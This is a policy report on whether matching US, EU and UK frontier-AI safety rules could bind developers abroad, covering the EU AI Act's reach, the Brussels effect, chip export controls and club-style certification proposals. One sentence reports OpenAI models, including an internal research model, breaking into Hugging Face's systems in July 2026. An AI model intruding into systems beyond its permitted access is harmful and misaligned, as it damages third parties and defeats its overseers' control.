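# Can Aligned US, EU and UK Safety Rules Bind AI Developers in Other Countries?

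## How one group's AI rules can reach developers elsewhere

AI safety rules require companies that build powerful AI models to take steps such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. Governments write these rules for their own territory, but the models cross borders easily. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Beijing, distributes its models in two ways, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It offers a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers DeepSeek controls and customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. It also releases open weights, meaning it posts a model's trained parameters online, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, for anyone to download, run and modify.

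If a bank in Frankfurt pays for hosted access, DeepSeek has revenue in the EU that a regulator can threaten, and DeepSeek can close the bank's account. If the bank downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, DeepSeek may earn nothing from it and cannot take the copy back. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights.

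Suppose that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and some partners adopted matching safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. This report calls them the allies, or the bloc. As of December 2026 they have no common standard, although the EU enforces its own law. DeepSeek would be an outside developer, meaning a company that builds AI models and is based in a country outside the bloc. The allies cannot simply order a company in China to comply, but their rules can still bind it if it sells into their market, if it depends on something they control, or if its own government copies the rules.

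### Selling into the regulated market

A law has extraterritorial scope when it covers people or companies outside the territory of the government that made it. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has this scope. Its *Article 2* covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (any country outside the EU). A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

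Almost everything then depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it reads the law in its *General FAQ*. Under that reading, a model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU by API, download, cloud service or integration into an application, so both of DeepSeek's channels count. This reading does not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice can reject it, but the Commission will enforce the law on that basis.

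Providers of free and open-source models can skip certain paperwork and, unlike other foreign providers, need not appoint a representative in the EU. They lose these exemptions if the model carries what the law calls systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs). Most frontier models will probably exceed that threshold, so releasing the weights does not exempt their developers.

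Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that precede a model's placing on the market. A company could therefore train a frontier model in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi, never offer it to Europeans, and have no obligations under the Act. It is less clear whether the company could then use the model privately and stay outside the Act. The European Commission treats internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The question came up after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model turned out to have had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house is outside the Act's scope.

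According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines keep the original developer responsible for a model that another company builds into its product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A developer that publishes its model's weights might therefore shift the legal duty by adding a line to the licence, even though the weights would remain as easy to download in the EU as before.

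Even where the law plainly applies, a regulator's leverage over a company depends on what the company stands to lose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, but a fine is much harder to collect from a company with no European customers, staff or bank accounts.

### Depending on something the bloc controls

Frontier models need specialised chips, which are made with specialised machines. Some stages of this supply chain are chokepoints, meaning that they are controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can deny the product to others. A government with authority over those suppliers can reach a developer that sells nothing in its market.

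The United States has already used this power over hardware. In October 2022, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, it put export controls on chipmaking equipment and on the most powerful chips for training language models. Those controls did not offer Chinese developers chips in return for safety testing. Such an offer would be a form of conditional access, under which outsiders may buy chips, rent cloud computing, use models or sell into a market only if they meet the bloc's standards. The two policies are easy to confuse because the same licensing office can run both, but a developer that is refused outright has no reason to change how it tests its models.

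The chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models, the channel over which market regulators have the least control. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) write that a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States, by the estimate of leading Chinese AI founders, and that Chinese support for open weights is a deliberate response to such constraints.

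A finished model can also be an input, since other companies build products on it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that in exchange Anthropic promised to search for security problems and repair them, to work on standards for later models, and to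 tell officials about any malicious activity it found.

This is only a partial precedent for conditional access, because an American company accepted the conditions and no foreign developer had to adopt a safety rule. The order did show that access can be cut off quickly, since foreign customers lost the models within hours. It also gave them a reason to look for suppliers whose products no government could switch off. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists the episode and the low cost of Chinese open-weight models among the reasons European companies have been moving to them.

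### A government that copies the rule

An outside developer's own country may also adopt the allies' rule as law. This is the most secure route for the allies, because a regulator with full powers over the company enforces the rule, and because the rule also covers companies that never sell abroad.

Governments copy foreign rules for several reasons. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a forecast written two years before the EU finished its AI law, Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a government may expect the EU's text to be good, encounter it in international negotiations, or get better trade terms by adopting it. If its larger companies already comply in order to sell in Europe, a matching law at home costs them little, and they may even ask for one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that exporters who have paid to meet a strict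 standard often want domestic rivals who do not export to bear the same cost. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she adds that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which makes them easier to copy for developing countries whose agencies and courts may be less skilled.

For frontier models, China's government matters most here. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, according to an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang see it moving towards a tiered system in which companies freely release basic capabilities, the state reviews frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. Such a system could restrict open release as much as an allied rule would. But Beijing has its own security reasons for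 it, so adopting it would be weak evidence that allied rules had spread.

### Convergence and the Brussels effect

Regulatory convergence occurs when separate jurisdictions come to require the same or compatible things, whatever the cause. Governments can bring it about deliberately through harmonisation, negotiating a common standard that each writes into law. Mutual recognition is less demanding, because governments keep their own rules and agree only that a test or approval done in one country counts in another. If the EU accepted a British laboratory's evaluation of a model in place of its own, a developer would test once for both markets even though the two laws differed in other ways.

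Rules can also converge without any agreement. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Bradford gave that name to the EU's ability to spread its standards abroad without help from international institutions or other governments. Her more technical term for this is "unilateral regulatory globalization" (Columbia Law School, *The Brussels Effect*, 2013). The effect depends on conditions such as a large market and a capable regulator. Bradford distinguishes the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies choose for commercial reasons to apply EU rules outside the EU, from the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

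People use the term "Brussels effect" loosely. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, lists four things it can mean: the EU law's direct application to foreign companies, copying by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the entry of EU standards into international agreements. People most often miss the difference between direct application and voluntary adoption. A Korean developer that tests its model because it sells in France is obeying EU law. If it then offers the same tested model in Brazil, where no law requires the tests, it is adopting the EU standard voluntarily, which is the de facto effect. Chip controls are neither, and Bradford excludes threats and sanctions from her theory, which covers what companies do when the only pressure on them is the prospect of losing a market.

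A company can differentiate its product, selling a compliant version in the regulated market and another version elsewhere, instead of applying one standard everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expect differentiation to be expensive where a developer must change a basic feature early and then maintain two products side by side. A rule about what goes into training a frontier model would probably make differentiation expensive, because a second training run costs so much. A rule about filters on a hosted service would not, because the company can turn a filter on in Paris and off in Jakarta.

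### Which developers the rules would have to reach

The routes work very differently on different companies, and much of the disagreement about allied rules comes from people having different companies in mind.

Market access gives the bloc strong influence over developers that earn much of their revenue there, since leaving would cost them more than complying with most safety rules. For the EU alone, the obvious examples are American. Huxiu reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, while no Chinese model developer had. But if the United States joined the bloc, those American companies would be bound by law at home. Their behaviour towards the EU is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese or Emirati developer would behave towards the bloc.

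Another kind of developer earns little in the bloc but releases open weights that people there use, so it may have little to lose from a fine or a ban. The savings go to the users and can be large. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, according to Huxiu. Regulators can still act against users, because the EU AI Act also covers organisations in the EU that deploy AI systems, and a bank in Frankfurt cannot ignore its supervisor. This gives the bank's customers some protection but does nothing about criminals who download the same weights. Some companies are a mix of the two kinds. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also has a commercial partnership with the German engineering group Siemens, which is building Qwen into its software.

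The remaining kind of developer is inside the bloc today but could leave. The worry is leakage, the part of a regulated activity or risk that reappears beyond the rules' reach. A company that moved abroad but kept its European and American customers would still fall under rules on selling, and would escape mainly those on training and internal use. Bradford argues that market rules work on consumers because they stay put, and fail on capital because it can move. Frontier development involves both, since its customers stay put but its researchers, money and perhaps data centres can move.

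There are three main views on whether matching safety rules in the US, the EU, the UK and partner countries would change what developers elsewhere do, and which developers they would affect. The first is that a large enough market is sufficient, because serious developers will comply in order to sell there and will find it cheaper to follow one standard than several. The second is that this won't influence developers who don't need that market, so the allies must make access to chips, cloud computing and models conditional on safety. The third is that strict rules will push development to places with looser ones, or split the world into rival systems with separate suppliers and standards. These views rest on different guesses about how much it costs a developer to keep two versions of a model, how long the allies can control access to those resources, and how easily a frontier laboratory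 can move.

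## The view that a large market is enough

The most optimistic of the three views, that the size of the allies' market would be enough by itself, comes mainly from Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect. Her examples are European and mostly concern areas such as food, chemicals and privacy, but she presents the theory as general, so any jurisdiction that met her five conditions should be able to do what the EU has done.

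### Bradford's five conditions

A jurisdiction needs a large consumer market to bind foreign companies. Its influence over any one company, though, depends on how much that company sells there compared with elsewhere, because a company with plenty of other buyers can sell to them instead. Bradford gives cars as a case where the EU's market was not enough. An EU directive on old vehicles, covering recyclable parts and toxic metals, had almost no effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in the EU, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adjusted to it.

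The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish companies that break them, above all by excluding them from the market. It must prefer strict rules too, because a company that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy looser ones, so only the strictest regulator's rule can spread. In consumer and environmental protection, the strictest regulator was the United States until the 1980s and has been the EU since. If two regulators are strict about different things, a company that cannot separate its markets may have to meet both sets of rules, which together are tougher than either alone.

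The rules must also apply to what Bradford calls an inelastic target, such as consumers, who don't move abroad to avoid them. An EU tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres. But a company must meet a European food safety rule or stop selling to Europe's shoppers, and Bradford finds that companies rarely stop.

These four conditions explain only why companies comply inside the regulated market. For the rule to spread, the company's product or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that following different standards in different places is impossible or too expensive. The obstacle can be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company. American authorities had already cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical.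 Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in the EU, so it had to change its practices worldwide.

Companies often follow one market's rules everywhere because keeping products separate would cost too much. American farmers could in principle grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other crops for Europe. But pollen drifts between fields, and they would need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, so some grow only the varieties that the EU has approved. Where separation is cheap, companies can follow a rule only in the market that requires it. Film distributors put different region codes on DVDs, and a multinational can follow European labour law in Europe and pay lower wages elsewhere.

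Bradford concludes that where her conditions hold, the stricter regulator wins even against an equal power that disagrees with it. She is replying to Daniel Drezner, who argued that standards converge when the great powers agree and split into rival standards when they disagree. If she is right, the EU could bind foreign AI developers on its own and an agreement with the United States would add little, whereas the agreement matters a great deal if Drezner is right. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the United States, China and Europe as the three powers that still lead digital governance, so an allied standard would put two of them on the same side.

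### A forecast for AI

In their 2022 forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act. They thought both the de facto and the de jure effect were likely for parts of the draft.

They also added to Bradford's theory, which focuses mainly on market size, by considering which firms sell in the market. A few multinationals can spread the fixed costs of compliance over many customers and settle on the same strategy, so that none of them loses out to the others by complying. Local firms don't operate abroad, so they can't spread a rule to other countries. EU chemical rules spread and EU metal rules did not, because chemicals trade globally and the metal industry is mostly regional. They thought AI looked more like chemicals, and estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world AI market.

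Their more confident predictions were about some of the uses of AI that the draft classed as high-risk. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. They expected the rules to spread for AI in medical devices, since manufacturers usually make one device for the whole world and would not want to repeat their safety studies. They also thought it plausible that the rules would spread for software for hiring and managing workers, but were less certain about legal software and biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical traits). They expected little spread in policing, border control and credit scoring, where governments or national firms dominate. A duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot would also be easy to confine to Europe, since a company can add a line of text for European users only.

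Siegmann and Anderljung were more tentative about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include today's frontier models. The Commission's draft did not cover these models, but the two saw four ways developers might comply anyway. The final law might bind them directly, business customers might demand compliance by contract, compliance might help their reputation, or they might start selling high-risk products themselves. Even then, developers would probably comply only in Europe if they could do so by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little more on a small set of extra data) instead of retraining it.

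The EU later added duties for general-purpose models to the Act, which removes one of these doubts. But another part of the forecast is less helpful to the optimists. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was less likely to reach China, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products already, as ByteDance had with TikTok. The companies they expected to apply EU rules worldwide were American, and those companies would already be inside an allied bloc.

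For the de jure effect they described four channels:

- Blueprint adoption, or copying a text that looks good. Ideas from the EU's expert group on AI ethics had already entered principles that 42 countries signed through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
- Multilateralism, or the EU's influence in negotiations and in bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization.
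- The de facto channel, or lobbying by companies that already comply. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case for an EU rule, a voluntary scheme for environmental management.
- Conditionality, or better trade terms for countries with equivalent laws. They considered this implausible for AI at the time, because the draft did not include such terms.

They thought blueprint adoption and multilateralism were the most likely of these, and that copying was more likely in China than at the federal level in the United States. They also warned that a similar law abroad does not prove EU influence, since two governments facing the same problem may choose the same solution.

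Other countries seem to have copied the EU AI Act more slowly than the forecast implied. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that the Act's complexity and up-front costs have pushed other governments towards lighter, sector-specific rules that borrow the EU's language about trustworthy AI but leave out its rulebook. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also expects the Act to have limited influence. There are exceptions, such as Chile, which Greenleaf cites as emulating the Act. In August 2025 Bradford listed Australia, Brazil, Canada and India among the countries working on AI laws, but a country can regulate AI without following the EU. CEPA accepts that a serious AI accident could lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

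### The developer's choice in numbers

Suppose that a developer outside the bloc sells a model in many countries and one market adopts a safety rule. The developer can leave that market, comply and sell the compliant version everywhere, or comply and keep a second version for everyone else. Its best choice depends on four amounts:

- R, its profit from the regulated market;
- F, the fixed cost of complying, such as testing and documentation;
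- L, the profit it loses elsewhere if it sells the compliant version everywhere, because some customers there like it less or because each extra customer adds to the cost of compliance;
- D, the cost of keeping two versions, including duplicated development and the work of checking which customers are where.

If the developer complies, it will choose the smaller of L and D. So it complies if R is greater than F plus that smaller amount, and it then sells one version worldwide if L is below D. This simplifies the profit comparison that Siegmann and Anderljung set out.

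In an invented example, there are three markets, each worth 70 in profit to the developer, and F is 60, L is 40 and D is 80.

| Situation | Profit at stake (R) | Fixed cost (F) | Smaller of L and D | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market has a rule | 70 | 60 | 40 | 100 | Stays out |
| Three markets have matching rules | 210 | 60 | 40 | 100 | Complies |
| Three markets have unrelated rules | 210 | 180 | 40 | 220 | Stays out |

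With matching rules, the developer pays for compliance once and keeps all three markets. With unrelated rules, it pays three times, and the total is slightly more than the markets are worth. Entering only one or two of the markets would not help, because the developer would still lose 40 elsewhere and have less profit to cover that loss.

This is what convergence adds to a large market, and partial convergence can be enough. In the last row, compliance costs 180 and the developer falls short by 10. If the three regulators accepted each other's results on a few tests, and this saved the developer more than 10, it would comply even though the rules still differed in other ways.

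Convergence changes whether mid-sized developers comply. A company that earned 700 in each market would comply whether or not the rules matched, and matching rules would just save it money. A company that earned 5 in each would stay out either way. So Bradford can be right that one strict regulator is enough for the largest companies, and a bloc can still bring in others that no single regulator could.

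A lower cost of differentiation makes it easier for the bloc to protect its own residents, but less likely that anyone else benefits. The developer in the table sells one version worldwide once it complies, because 40 is less than 80. If D were only 5, it would comply even for a single market, because 70 is more than 65, but it would keep selling the old version everywhere else.

The table keeps L at 40 throughout. In practice, L should fall as the bloc grows, because fewer customers remain outside the rules. It should rise if rivals offer those customers a cheaper or less restricted model.

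### Where the model fails

Some developers earn almost nothing in the bloc, and for them no plausible amount of convergence makes R large enough. But R should count all the business that a regulator can reach, not just income from the model. A company like Alibaba, with its Siemens partnership, has more to lose in Europe than one that only publishes weights. This may partly explain why some developers have been cautious. According to FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere*, the largest open-source provider held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk.

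Open weights cause a different problem, because the model assumes that a company's product leaves the market with the company. When a carmaker leaves Europe, it stops delivering cars there, so European drivers get either compliant cars or none from that company, and the regulator has done its job either way. When a developer of open weights gives up its European business, it pays neither F nor L, but the AI model that the rule was meant to cover remains in use in Europe.

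So "stays out" in the table means different things for different products. For a hosted model, it means the bloc's residents are mostly safe from the model but lose its benefits, while for open weights it means the rule has failed.

### The five conditions applied to frontier models

The allies would easily have a large enough market in total. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 estimate that the United States and the EU alone accounted for more than half of spending on AI. But Bradford's condition concerns each company's own sales, and the allied market may be only a small part of sales for Chinese developers that sell mainly at home, as Europe was for American carmakers.

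Depending on foreign companies can also weaken a large market's power over them. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Europe will struggle to enforce rules against companies it cannot do without, and puts the three largest American providers' share of the European cloud market at roughly 70%. If the United States joined the bloc, American law would bind those companies as well. The same problem could still arise with Chinese open-weight models if European businesses came to rely on them.

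Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The 2021 draft of the AI Act required data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, which is close to impossible, and Siegmann and Anderljung took this as a sign that the drafters did not fully understand the technology. The Commission also expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra staff to enforce the Act. Those national figures matter less for frontier developers because the Commission itself now supervises general-purpose models. But checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities is still specialised work, and a bloc could share the people who know how to do it, which may be a bigger advantage than its size.

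The EU's commitment to strict rules looked more secure in 2022 than it does now. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the Commission proposed deferring parts of the AI Act after pressure from large technology companies, and that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. This does not prove that American pressure caused the delay, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began in August 2026. But Bradford's theory treats strictness as a jurisdiction's own choice, and a trading partner can use tariffs to discourage that choice. If the United States joined the bloc, that pressure might ease, but the United States would also gain a say in the common rules, which might end up looser than the EU's.

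Frontier models only partly meet the condition about inelastic targets, because laboratories can move, though their customers rarely will. Some customers may also get around the rules with a VPN, a service that makes their connection appear to come from another country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a few businesses might move operations abroad to avoid the rules, but that this would usually cost too much.

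Developers can also respond by delaying products. The FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply. The figures are self-reported, and the AI Act is not law in the UK, so it may not explain all the delays. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that companies will hurry to comply to avoid losing the market.

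Whether a product is non-divisible depends on what the rule requires. Tesla complied with European driver-assistance rules by using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe, and it left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Regional filters on a hosted model work in much the same way.

Open weights are much harder to divide by market. If a developer published a strict version for Europe and a permissive one for everyone else, Europeans would soon be using the permissive one. The farmers in Bradford's example had a similar problem with spreading pollen, and they grew only what the EU allowed. But non-divisibility only means that there will be one version, and a developer with few customers in the bloc can choose one that breaks the bloc's rules.

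There is some evidence that companies outside the EU are paying attention to the AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were in the United States than in any other country. This gives some support to the view that a large market is enough, but a company can mention a law without changing its products, and most of these companies probably use AI rather than develop frontier models. The article also acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by changing only their European services.

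For a hosted frontier model, the tests and paperwork are the parts of a safety rule most likely to spread. Once a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a weapon, it knows the answer for every country where it sells the same model. It can limit the safeguards it adds afterwards to the bloc. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that these might spread too, because a company that has found a fault in its European product may have trouble convincing an American court that it did not know about the same fault in its American product. They add that this risk could instead give companies a reason to keep their European products and risk teams separate.

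## The view that allies must make access conditional

Developers that earn almost nothing in the allies' market lose very little by ignoring its rules. Supporters of conditional access therefore want the allies to bargain with something those developers need and cannot easily get elsewhere, above all advanced chips.

Most of the proposals put the condition on governments instead of companies. A government that wants chips for its whole economy has a reason to regulate every developer on its territory, including one that only publishes open weights and has no foreign revenue to lose.

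### Nordhaus's climate club

The theory comes from climate policy. Nordhaus (2015) argued in *Climate Clubs* that countries keep failing to agree on deep emissions cuts because of free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for.

Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, and a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers a tenth of that damage. Acting alone, the country will spend no more than $2.50 to avoid emitting a ton, although the world would gain if it spent up to $25. In a world of ten such countries, carbon prices would settle at 10% of the efficient level. Using countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus gets about 12%.

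A treaty alone doesn't solve this, because no country has to sign it. As more countries join, the best price for the group rises, and so does the amount each member saves by leaving. In a simplified version with identical countries, Nordhaus found that only groups of two or three were stable.

Safety rules for frontier models create a similar temptation. When a country makes its developers test models for bioweapon abilities, their releases slow down, but much of the protection goes to people in other countries.

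Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. A duty on carbon content would miss too many emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would barely affect its coal power stations.

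He tested the club in a model with 15 regions. The table shows the position of the United States in the case where the target price is $25 and the other high-income countries have already joined.

| Net benefit to the US, $ billion a year | Joins | Stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% penalty tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better outside, where it benefits from other countries' cuts and spends almost nothing on cuts of its own. The 4% tariff costs it $15.6 billion a year if it stays out. If it joins, it gains $36.7 billion by charging the tariff to the countries still outside.

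Nordhaus ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and no region joined the club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough for every region to join. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to get more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the penalty.

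The allies could make the same mistake by setting safety rules that are too strict. Stricter rules don't make chips more valuable to a country outside the alliance, so at some point its government will decide that getting the chips isn't worth following the rules.

AI is also harder for a club to control than carbon. Nordhaus assumed that every ton does the same damage, so a club that covers most emissions gets most of the benefit. If the danger is a single model that helps someone make a pandemic virus, one country outside the rules could undo much of what the others achieve. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model and warned that they would raise different design problems.

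### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed version of this view for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. The IAIO would then certify countries after checking that they had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies.

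The main reason for this division of labour is secrecy. An international body that inspected the leading laboratories would learn how they build their models, and that knowledge could spread through its staff or a break-in. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator checks whether other countries' authorities meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its authority does not.

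Members of the IAIO would refuse to import or sell AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to such countries. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his proposal on the governance of nuclear energy. An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop the safeguards and certify national regulatory systems. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system could not import state-of-the-art AI chips.

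Belfield relies on chips because few companies can supply them. He writes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments could also restrict chips at home, to stop any company that refused oversight from collecting enough for a frontier training run.

A chip ban takes effect before a model exists, so it can reach a developer that has no customers in the bloc and plans to give its weights away. Conditions on market access work worst against such a developer. But a chip ban does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

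The most generous offer to outsiders is in O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, whose title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home, with standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks;
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
- to stop non-members from undermining the other two commitments.

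Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would negotiate the standards and an intergovernmental organisation would publish them. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomats to find and correct lapses. Non-members and expelled members would lose access to frontier chips and software, and the controls could extend to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

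The shared benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design these benefits from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

Nordhaus deliberately kept payments out of his club because members could keep renegotiating the split. If three members divide a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be undone the same way. O'Keefe worries that a country might take chips or model weights and then leave. Access to a hosted model would be safer to offer because the supplier can switch it off, but the recipient may value it less for the same reason.

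### The companies' proposals

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition's members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards.

In the United States, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not propose an international certification body. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards.

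These standards go well beyond testing models. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and would help defend one another, which makes the coalition partly a military alliance. A government could therefore accept every safety rule and still not qualify.

Amodei took the idea to G7 leaders at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes a closed lunch on 17 June at which he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States lead a coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei's suggestions included structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

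OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum to set testing standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the financial crisis. People who spoke to CNBC said Carney also agreed that the United States could lead the coalition.

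Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes common standards as a pathway to "continued access to the frontier models" in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. The other leaders had an immediate reason to care, because five days earlier the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. French president Emmanuel Macron wanted European access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

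The lunch produced nothing binding. The Next Web notes that several accounts called it a conversation rather than a negotiation. It also notes that the G7's earlier work on AI, starting with the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, has produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the same day for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, Quartz reported.

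Two weeks later Altman explicitly tied his forum to access in a *Financial Times* article, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would sit on the forum and set the standards, and it would provide the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the forum as certifying both countries and companies, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Altman's version seems to let a company qualify even if its government does not, which the IAIO and the Secure Chips Agreement would not allow.

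### From rule to sanction

The IAIO is the easiest of these designs to follow from start to finish. In one scenario, the allies set it up and the United Arab Emirates stays out at first.

Trager and colleagues give one possible approach, in which the IAIO's standard would require licences for anyone training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, AI companies that use large amounts of computing power, and operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Each member would write these rules into its own law. In the stronger version of the design, a member would also have to ban trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate.

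Suppose that a developer in Abu Dhabi trains a model and licenses it to a Korean phone maker. The phone maker wants to sell its phones in Germany, where the law in this example requires every AI system in a product's supply chain to come from a certified country. It therefore replaces the model with one from a certified country, and the developer loses a customer. When the developer orders chips for its next model, the American authorities refuse an export licence.

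If the Emirati government then decides to join, it has to pass a licensing law and show that it can enforce the law. If it has too few specialists, it can ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own courts and agencies keep the power to punish them. If an audit finds gaps, other members can help close them. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

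Once the country has its certificate, the phone maker can use its developers' new models again. The Emirates must now impose the same trade bans on countries still outside. It may still not get the chips, though, because Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient. A government that thinks Washington might refuse them anyway has less reason to seek certification.

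The Abu Dhabi model that started the dispute also poses a problem. If the import rule depends on where a company trained its model, that model remains banned even after the country joins. If the allies accept it after new tests, other developers may train their models first and ask their governments to join later.

### Checking that members comply

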